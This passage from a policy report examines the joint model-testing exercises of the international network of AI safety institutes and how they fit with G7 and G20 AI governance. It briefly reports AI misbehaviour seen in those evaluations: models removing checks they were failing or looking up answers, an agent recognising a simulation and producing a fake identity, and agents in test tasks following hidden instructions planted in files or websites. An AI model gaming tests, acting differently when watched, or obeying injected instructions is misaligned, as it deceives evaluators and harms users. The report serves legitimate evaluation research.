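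The American absence from the multilingual exercise is not entirely certain. The multilingual paper does not list the United States as a participant, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one in the February 2025 round, which also had a cybersecurity part.

### How one maths test gave different results

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and met every week to compare their work. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that two of them were probably too easy to show differences between strong models, but this mattered little because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. The Network's *Improving International Testing of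 Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 percentage points lower.

| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after debugging (%) | Reading (F1 score) |
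|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

To find out why, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If the limit is too low, the model can be cut off before it reaches its answer. The other was output parsing, the way the testing software extracts the final answer from the model's working. If the software extracts the wrong text, it will mark a correct answer as wrong.

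With the settings aligned, Singapore's score for the same model rose from about 90 percent to 96.2 percent. If Singapore had tested alone, it would probably have published the lower score, believing it was accurate.

#### A gap that debugging could not close

The gap was wider on the reading test, SQuAD2.0, and had a different cause. The test includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, to see whether the model will make something up. The institutes scored it with F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model cannot get a high score by doing well on only one of them.

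The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent time improving them for this test, and scored 82.7.

All of these numbers were correct. The American result was closer to what the model could do with skilful prompting, and the British result was closer to what it did with plain instructions. But if a government had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed on the American result and failed on the British one.

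The institutes documented their choices and discussed results across a range of prompting methods instead of relying on a single score. They also proposed registering test designs in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

The Americans ran the remaining benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and used them in the next exercise.

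### Do safeguards work in other languages?

In the multilingual exercise, institutes tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), an early account presented in Paris, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. Vij, Chua and colleagues give the fullest account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

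The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Another model then classified each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators from the institutes checked its classifications.

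On average, the annotators found 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 percent. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili the annotators found only about 50 percent of at least one model's responses acceptable. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in several other languages.

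#### Problems with the judge

The judging model's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 percent of Japanese responses and 15 percent of Telugu ones. Disagreement exceeded 5 percent in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, a response opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information, and the judging model rated it acceptable. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The response mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require. The judging model gave the response credit for the warning, while the human annotator thought the response encouraged the test.

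Translation caused a subtler problem. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so even a perfect translation of the prompt could not test for infringement there.

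The results are indicative at best, because they come from one run per language, most languages had few annotators, and the institutes had checked only a few languages for consistency beforehand. They still show that developers cannot assume their English safeguards will work in other languages, and that relying on a model alone to grade the tests is not enough for the institutes.

### Testing agents

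The most ambitious exercise was about AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the strand on cybersecurity.

#### Fraud and leaks

The fraud and leaks strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It left out Cantonese and Malay, which the earlier multilingual exercise had included, and added Hindi. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as getting a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or website with a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money elsewhere. A third set had no malicious intent but still carried a risk, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.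 The tools were simulated, so the tests could not hurt anyone.

One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. These rates are much lower than those in the multilingual exercise, and Seah and colleagues think this may mean that agents have greater safety problems, although the models and tasks were different.

An agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes dangerous behaviour with incompetence, and a more capable agent could score better without being more cautious.

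Judging was also harder. One judging model disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators marked it as a failure, but a judging model sometimes marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

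Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for an American social security application and then advised the user to do such exercises "responsibly and ethically". If agents behave differently when they think a situation is artificial, the test results may not predict what they would do for a real user.

France and South Korea ran variations. France rewrote the judge's instructions, which had asked it to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew it. South Korea varied the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models were generally safer, but one did worse than its smaller version on fraud, and the institute could not determine why.

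#### Cybersecurity

In the cybersecurity strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two open models on "capture the flag" puzzles, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The United States did not take part, but the institutes used a version of Cybench that the American centre had built.

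They began with the same settings and then changed one at a time, which was a more orderly way to study the problem the pilot had run into by accident. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and most other changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of its tools. Higher temperature hurt one model but not the other.

The findings on token use may be the most useful to other testers. One model used its whole allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench. When the institutes doubled the allowance, the model solved hardly any more puzzles, because it had been wasting tokens. Returns began to diminish before 1 million tokens for both models.

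Repeating the test was more useful. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt could easily give a misleading result. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leaks strand reported only one run for each model in each language.

### Who does the testing

The exercises pooled expertise, but a few institutes did most of the work. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published accounts of all three exercises and recorded what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the one on agents. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises.

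Kenya's institute took on a larger role over time. In the multilingual exercise, it annotated and analysed the Kiswahili responses. For the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and worked on the cybersecurity analysis. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the framework for scoring them.

The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part to check the first two, and this division of labour gave the people best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili little control over the tools that made them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise.

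The documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Canada is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, so money alone does not explain why the two did not have bigger roles. The pilot made it obvious that having one institute run everything avoids accidental differences in settings, but others may not notice if that institute makes a mistake. Japan and Australia partly made up for this in the multilingual exercise by repeating the tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

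### A name without "safety"

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS research conference. They adopted the Network's present name, which omits the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator.

The UK government presented the name change as a matter of focus. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress", and the British institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, said that systems developed and used globally needed a global approach to evaluation. Neither explained why the word "safety" was dropped. MLex, a trade publication, noted the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement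 and evaluation science* was more favourable, describing a move from institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable methods.

The favourable reading has some merit. From the pilot onwards, the institutes said they cared more about methods than results. Singapore's 6.3-point error in a school maths test shows why methods matter, since a safety claim is worth little if two competent testers cannot reproduce it.

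But the work did change. Before San Diego, the members jointly tested whether models would help with crime, leak private data or solve hacking puzzles. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents, and in 2026 the Network has produced documents instead. The name change cannot be the whole cause, because the exercises stopped appearing in July 2025, five months before it. The members also now say the purpose of their work is mainly to promote trust and adoption, much as the G7 leaders did at Kananaskis that summer.

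### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the Network published the points of agreement from San Diego. They appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use, and set up the test to match
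- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- estimate uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would disagree with any of these points, but several address problems that the institutes had met in practice. In the pilot, the American and British teams got different reading scores partly because they had not decided whether they were measuring the model's best performance.

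The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm
- what to put first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its tools and filters, and not only the model inside it.

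The question about risk models matters most for policy. Without a risk model, a government may learn that an AI model scored 60 percent on a chemistry test and not know whether to worry.

Three institutes published their own answers in July, which UK AISI summarised. Singapore dealt with whole systems and recommended realistic test environments and a mix of automated and human marking. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as data on weapons or successful jailbreaks. France advised evaluators with limited resources to work out which decision a test will inform, start with a test that needs few resources, and test further only if it finds a signal. The questions about risk models and templates remain open.

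### The guide of July 2026

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first full guide, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, the companies and other organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model marks the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests.

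The guide advises evaluators to first define the ability they want to measure, then look for benchmarks that measure it and are neither too easy nor too hard. They should also consider contamination, meaning the model may have seen the questions during training. If a model does the marking, people should check a representative sample of its marks.

The most specific advice is about elicitation, the process of adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who adjusts a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, and then reports the score on those same questions, will overstate its ability. The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

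1. an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out
2. a tuning set, usually 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for improving prompts and settings
3. an evaluation set, usually 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator does not look at until the final test.

These percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

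Evaluators should start with small runs, keep full logs, and investigate any large difference from the developer's published scores. Investigating such a difference would probably have caught Singapore's error in the pilot. Evaluators should also look for cheating, since models have found answers online or removed the checks they were failing. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this, though a model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

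#### What the guide leaves out

The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Governments worried about cyberattacks or weapons most need help with these subjects. The guide also does not explain how to interpret results, such as how to decide whether a score is alarming.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science focused its guide on automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first, and it pointed readers to other guidance on several of the subjects the guide leaves out. Automated tests are a reasonable place to begin, but the members had already spent months testing safeguards and agents together, and a guide based on that experience would have been harder for anyone else to write. UK AISI says the next set of best practices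 will focus particularly on agents.

### What the Network cannot do

The Network has no legal powers of its own, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model. Every model it has named in its joint exercises was available for anyone to download. Access to closed models comes through national arrangements. Japan's institute, for example, signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. The EU AI Office has a legal power to demand access, but that power does not extend to the other nine members.

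It cannot set rules either. An evaluator can ignore the July guide without penalty, and a developer can release a model that did badly in a joint test. A government or standards body could choose to make the guide's advice a requirement.

The Network also cannot speak for its members' governments, which describe it differently. In February 2026, the British institute presented the points of agreement as a way to build trust and support adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In the same statement, the centre promised to keep advocating for US interests.

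Other governments presumably pursue their interests in the Network too, but they have been less blunt about it. American influence on the content is easy to find. NIST pointed out that the points of agreement reflected many of the centre's own efforts, and the July guide relies heavily on NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. However, the borrowed material is ordinary advice about measurement, and the members also agreed to consider other languages and cultures, which is unlikely to have been an American demand. The statement may do more harm to the Network's reputation, since a country outside it could reasonably ask whether its "international" methods serve one member's foreign policy.

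### Since the summer of 2026

The Network does not appear to have held another full meeting or published another joint document since Seoul. Its members have been working in pairs instead.

The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October. Thirty participants discussed multilingual testing and attacks on models that handle images and sound as well as text. The two institutes announced no joint plan, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

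Britain and Canada went further on 13 October. Under the partnership announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier models and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most of the Network's members are not in the Five Eyes, which suggests that close allies will share the most worrying findings among themselves while the Network works on methods that can be made public.

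In the Paris Declaration in November, nine heads of state and government and nine companies recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The Network would be an obvious body to run the repository, but the signatories did not assign it that role. Only four of its ten members' governments signed (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), and the United States did not, according to the list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

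## Where do the G7, the G20 and the safety institutes duplicate or complement one another?

The G7 and the G20 duplicate each other mainly when they state principles. The safety institutes test models, which neither group does. The institutes' work should complement the G7's, because the G7 gets companies to describe how they manage risks and the institutes can examine how those companies' models behave. So far, almost nobody has connected the two efforts, and the G7 and the institutes have no shared system for reporting incidents.

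| Function | G7 | G20 | Safety institutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating principles | Hiroshima principles and code | 2019 principles, Carolina Principles | Principles for running evaluations only | Duplicated between G7 and G20 |
| Defining risks | Several lists of dangers | Little beyond finance | Turn some dangers into tests | Complementary, but nobody sets limits |
| Testing models | Asks developers to test | Encourages "measurement science" | Run tests and compare methods | Complementary |
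| Getting companies to disclose | OECD questionnaire | Nothing comparable | Publish some of their own results | Complementary in theory, unconnected in practice |
| Sharing incidents | Asks developers to share information | Nothing specific | No joint system | Mostly missing |
| Helping countries with little expertise | Friends Group, AI Hub | Texts on development and training | Guide for new evaluators, joint exercises | Duplicated on adoption, thin on testing |

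### The six functions

#### Stating principles

Each G7 government has endorsed at least four sets of principles that apply to AI: the OECD's and the G20's from 2019, the Hiroshima principles from 2023 and the Carolina Principles from 2026. The G20 deliberately repeated the OECD's text in 2019, but the later texts overlap less. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima principles mainly for developers of advanced AI, while the G20 wrote the Carolina Principles for governments dealing with any new technology.

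The G7 and the G20 differ on timing. Under the G7's Hiroshima code, developers should test a system before releasing it. G20 ministers want governments to weigh the drawbacks of delay and to speed up permits for pilot projects. If a government cited the G7 code to seek another month of testing, a company could cite the G20 ministers' position to object.

The institutes hardly overlap with the G7 and G20 in setting principles for how companies or governments should behave. The Network's points of agreement from February 2026 are principles of a kind, but they cover how to run an evaluation.

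#### Defining risks

The G7 has listed the dangers of advanced AI several times, with slight differences. The longest list, in the Hiroshima code, ranges from weapons to models that copy themselves. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers mentioned design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse by malicious actors. When they met again online on 20 October, France, as chair, also listed unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. G20 members have agreed on much less. Their finance ministers discussed risks to the financial sector, and their innovation ministers agreed on nothing about dangerous capabilities.

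The institutes complement the G7 and the G20 by turning a phrase such as "offensive cyber capabilities" into tasks that a model either completes or fails. Members of the Network have done this together for fraud, data leaks and hacking.

But neither the G7 nor the Network has decided what level of capability is too dangerous. The G7 left that judgement to developers, and the Network's members have not even agreed whether an evaluation needs a risk model. Companies therefore set their own limits, in documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and can change them. This gap matters more than the repeated lists, because a government that receives a worrying test result has no agreed level at which to act.

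#### Testing models

The division of labour is clearest in testing. The G7 asks developers to test their models, the OECD publishes the developers' reports, and the institutes have the staff to run tests themselves. The G7 agreed the Hiroshima code just before the British government set up the first institute, which helps explain why the code recommends independent testing without giving government testers a role.

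The institutes duplicate some work, since several of them can test the same model, but this is often useful. Singapore's mistake in the 2024 maths test was discovered only because the American and British institutes had run the same test. The burden falls partly on developers, who may get similar requests for access from several governments.

#### Getting companies to disclose

Of the G7, the G20 and the safety institutes, only the G7 has a standing system for getting companies to report on their safety work, the OECD questionnaire. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of staff posts analysing the reports made under the questionnaire's new version.

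Companies are more likely to face duplicate work in Europe. A company that offers an advanced model in the EU must document it under the AI Act, and may then describe the same practices again in the OECD's questionnaire. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* compares the questionnaire with the EU's instruments and presents them as complementary. Companies can probably reuse some of their answers. But the AI Office can check what a company writes against the model itself, which makes the European documents better evidence, even if the public sees less of them.

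The institutes mostly disclose their own findings, and a government can stop them, as Washington did in June.

#### Sharing incidents

None of the three handles AI incident reporting well. The G7 has not named a body to receive the information that the Hiroshima code asks developers to share. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers incident reporting, but its questions are about an organisation's practices and policies, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A company can therefore describe how it would handle an incident without disclosing whether it has had one. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which it compiles mainly from news reports. The monitor is useful for spotting trends but cannot uncover incidents that companies have kept quiet.

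In October, G7 ministers discussed the need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models, as 春夏冬 reported. Neither the G7 ministers nor the Network has set up a joint system for doing this. EU law does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the other members of the Network have no automatic right to see those reports.

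#### Helping countries with little expertise

The G7, the G20 and the safety institutes all offer help to countries with little expertise in AI, mostly with using the technology. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which began under Italy's G7 presidency, works with African partners on adoption, computing power and start-ups. The G20 concentrated on fair access to AI under its Indian, Brazilian and South African presidencies. These efforts overlap, but the need is so large that the duplication probably does little harm.

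Help with testing is harder to find. The Network provides the most, through its guide for new evaluators and its joint exercises. But as far as published records show, Kenya's institute has not run a model in any of those exercises.

Kenya's position also shows how poorly the schemes fit together. Kenya belongs to both the Friends Group and the Network, yet in January 2026 Kenyan companies were not eligible to submit a Hiroshima report. In October the G7 invited Kenya to the digital ministers' meeting, but only for the session on protecting minors online. The session on AI security was for G7 members and the OECD, although Kenya works on that subject with five G7 countries in the Network.

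### Has anyone used an institute's tests to check a company's report?

The G7 and the institutes arguably complement one another. An institute could test a company's model to check the claims in the company's unverified Hiroshima report. It could also use the report to decide what to test.

There seems to be no public example of either, and the choice of models helps to explain why. In its pilot exercise, the Network tested a model from Meta, which is not on the OECD's list of reporting companies. In the multilingual exercise, it tested one model from Mistral, which has not reported, and one from Google, which has, but the published results do not show which model got which score. The institutes that tested agents did not name their models. The US centre's published work in 2026 included two Chinese models, and China does not appear to meet any of the OECD's conditions, so their developers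 probably could not submit a report.

There is therefore little overlap between the companies that report and those whose models governments publicly test. The earliest work also came too soon, since the pilot ended months before the OECD published any reports.

OpenAI's 2025 report named two institutes as testing partners, but readers could not learn from this what the institutes had found.

The closest thing to a check came from outside the Hiroshima framework. On 1 December 2026 the British institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reporting that two OpenAI models it tested had broken into a simulated company network. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the company's policy. OpenAI has also submitted a report under the new version of the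 questionnaire, so an outside researcher could now compare the company's answers with the institute's findings.

#### What a proper check would involve

In OpenAI's first report, for example, the company said that its outside testers spoke 45 languages between them. An institute could have tested whether GPT-4o's safeguards worked equally well in several of those languages, as the Network did with two other models. The result would have been more informative than the number of languages the testers spoke.

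Such checks are difficult partly because many companies write about their practices as a whole, while institutes test particular models. A report can also go out of date within months, because developers release new models much more often than they fill in questionnaires. The first reports were also inconsistent in how they dealt with testing, audits and similar methods, according to Partnership on AI's *Building a Robust AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), so a tester would first have to work out what a company meant.

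The institutes also have a reason to avoid contradicting AI companies in public. Most institutes depend on voluntary access to closed models, and a company they have contradicted may be slower to cooperate next time. This is less of a risk for the EU AI Office because it has legal powers.

If an institute found a false answer, the OECD would have the evidence it now lacks to remove a company from the Hiroshima brand page. As a smaller first step, the OECD could ask companies which institutes tested their models, when, and where the public can read the results. This would extend the recommendation by Bogen and colleagues on independent auditors.

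### The promise of May 2026

The main formal link between the G7's AI work and the Network is one sentence in the declaration that G7 digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026. The ministers promised to "initiate discussions" during France's presidency with various stakeholders, including members of the Network and the OECD. These discussions were meant to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" and to promote innovation and adoption.

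A risk assessment framework is a set of rules for deciding how dangerous a model is, and companies and governments each use their own. If nobody knows how the ratings correspond, an official cannot tell whether two models with alarming ratings from different frameworks are equally dangerous. Even a rough table of equivalents would help both the OECD and the institutes.

The ministers promised very little, however. They could keep their promise by holding one meeting, and they did not agree to produce anything. They also planned to include individual members of the Network rather than the Network as a body, which left open who would speak for the other members.

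#### Did the talks take place?

The closest public follow-up is the online meeting of 20 October, which France held to build on the Paris meeting and the Evian summit. It only partly fulfilled the ministers' promise. According to 春夏冬, the seven G7 governments, the EU and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security. The Network is not on the list of participants. Five of those governments and the EU belong to it, but ministers and their representatives attended for them. The Network's four members from outside the G7 did not attend that session, although Kenya and South Korea joined the one on minors.

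The meeting produced a chair's statement, which carries less weight than the declaration that all the ministers had agreed in May. In it, France wrote that the discussion had shown members' jurisdictions converging on several approaches. The ministers had discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before putting a model on the market. The statement also recommends drawing on existing work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It names the Network as one source of such work, along with international standards bodies, an OECD working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

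This is useful recognition for the Network, but it isn't a comparison of risk assessment frameworks, and 春夏冬 does not mention one or a plan to produce one. Officials may have held quieter talks with the institutes, but they do not appear to have announced a result. France's presidency ends on 31 December, and the United States will then decide whether to continue.

#### A hint of disagreement

The October statement mostly describes what the ministers discussed, but it credits the French presidency alone with recognising that frontier models cross borders and that their opportunities and risks are therefore "inherently global". This may mean that at least one government would not endorse the idea.

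Three weeks later, almost the same sentence appeared in the Paris Declaration, which the United States did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the text, also contains much of what the ministers had promised to discuss in May. The signatories committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". They mentioned the Network and cited the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork. By going outside the G7, France got a fuller version of the link it had wanted, but without the United States, the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

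### How a finding about hacking would reach other governments

The British institute's December report is a good test of these arrangements because all the main groups have discussed the risk of hacking. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

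Other governments can read the published report, but their cybersecurity agencies would also want details the institute might withhold, such as which weaknesses the models found first, which defences slowed them down and how an attacker might copy the method. The G7, the G20 and the Network offer several routes for sharing these details.

| Channel | Who would receive the finding | Main limitation |
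|---|---|---|
| The Network | Testing bodies of nine other members | Its joint work is about methods, not warnings |
| G7 cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies | No known arrangement for receiving institutes' results |
| G7 cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators | Covers only the financial sector |
| G7 digital and technology working group | Officials who work on digital policy | They do not run defences |
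| G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries | Better suited to diplomacy than to technical warnings |
| G20 finance track and Financial Stability Board | Finance authorities, including China's and India's | Covers only finance, and members may not trust one another with details |

According to 春夏冬, the four G7 groups in the table are the existing channels that France listed in October. They report through separate tracks for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. A finding like the British one concerns all of them, which is why France raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate them. It is currently unclear which group should hear about such a finding first or who should inform the others.

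#### The G7 route

The cybersecurity working group looks like the best place for the technical details, because its members are the national agencies that help companies and public services defend themselves. It has already produced a document on the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which the G7 (2026) commended in a statement on cybersecurity. Such a bill lists a system's components, so that an organisation can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Germany and Italy negotiated the document, which came out in mid-May. Neither country belongs to the Network in its own right, so the working group could be a more direct source of warnings for them.

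The cyber expert group has the clearest instructions because of the leaders' request at Evian. The finance ministers have since gone a little further. After they met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The officials have not announced a date. In such an exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis to find out who would do what. An attack by a model with the abilities the British institute measured would be a realistic scenario. The exercises would be of limited use to a hospital or an electricity company.

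#### The Network and the G20

The Network would be most useful for checking whether another institute would get the same result. Its exercise on agents showed that a single attempt at a hacking test can mislead, so it is worth having a second institute repeat the test. To repeat the British test, an institute would need access to OpenAI's models, which requires its own agreement with the company, and to the simulated network, which the British institute would have to share. Japan's institute has had an agreement with OpenAI since May. As this year's coordinator of the Network, the British institute could at least put the subject on the agenda.

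The G20 has no equivalent channel for AI security. Its finance authorities could use the Financial Stability Board to warn banks, and that would reach China, India and Brazil, which the Network does not reach. The British government seems very unlikely to give the G20 details that could help an attacker, since Russia and China are members. A general warning is more plausible. The leaders meet in Miami less than two weeks after the institute's announcement, but nobody is required to discuss the announcement there.

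#### Who would be left out

The most sensitive details would probably not go through any of these routes. Britain and Canada plan to share such reports through the Five Eyes, under their partnership on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced the partnership on the Canadian side.

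A country's chances of learning more than the public report contains would therefore depend on which groups it belongs to. France, Germany, Italy and Japan could learn more through the G7's cybersecurity agencies. Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would have to rely on the Network or on their own ties with the UK. India and Brazil belong to neither the G7 nor the Network and would probably get the public report, perhaps with a warning to their banks. Attackers can use the same model against a company in any of these countries, so access to the information would follow existing alliances more closely than risk.

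### Proposals for closer links

#### Accepting one another's evaluations

In an essay for a collection on the Evian summit, Kenddrick Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola proposed that G7 governments accept one another's pre-release assessments of high-risk AI agents, in areas such as autonomous cyber defence and military decision support. Developers would not have to repeat the process for each government, and institutes with few staff could spend their time on new work. They argue that this would reduce the dangers of fragmented regulation without requiring governments to harmonise all their rules.

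Under the proposal, governments could safely accept one another's results only if they trusted the methods, but as the essay itself points out, there are no agreed international standards for assessing agents before release. The Network's pilot showed that two competent teams can get very different results for the same model. A government that relied on a less thorough attempt to bring out a model's abilities might believe that a dangerous model was harmless.

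The effect of recognition is also unclear. The British and American institutes cannot block a release, so accepting their assessments would have no direct legal effect in either country. It could have a legal effect in the EU, but the European Commission is unlikely to let the US centre, whose mission includes guarding against foreign regulation of American technology, decide whether American companies comply with European law. Recognition would be harder still for military systems, because governments are reluctant to show even their allies how they test them.

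A more modest version looks workable, in which institutes share the logs of their tests and each government draws its own conclusions. The Network's guide already advises evaluators to keep full logs, and sharing them would save some effort without obliging any government to accept another's verdict.

#### Common risk indicators and peer review

Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7 to add common risk indicators and peer review to the Hiroshima process. They also want it to update its catalogue of AI risks and publicly track what developers and governments have done about them. An indicator might be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, or the time a company takes to fix a serious flaw. In a peer review, participants would examine one another's work, as governments in the Financial Action Task Force already do with their controls on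 money laundering.

This would address two weaknesses of the current reports, which are hard to compare and unverified. Companies would probably resist, as they did when researchers suggested ranking the reports. Their objection would be reasonable for some numbers. A pass rate like the one in the Network's exercise on agents depends on both how dangerous and how incompetent a model is, so a company could improve it without making its model safer.

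Another obstacle is that the participants vary widely. An indicator designed for OpenAI would mean little for the Paris transport operator RATP or for a Korean school, so the OECD would need different indicators for different kinds of organisation. The OECD's new questionnaire already separates model developers from companies that use their models, which would make this easier.

The institutes would be well placed to help the OECD choose the indicators for model developers. If the OECD chose figures that an institute could measure for itself, companies would know that their reports might be checked. This would probably encourage honest reporting more than peer review by other companies, which may avoid examining a report closely because they don't want the same scrutiny of their own.

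#### A shared system for incidents

Chan, Alden and Bjola also proposed a shared system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents in critical sectors, which could grow into a joint G7 early warning system. The reporting system would fill the clearest gap among the six functions. The G7 could start with the cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators that already work together.

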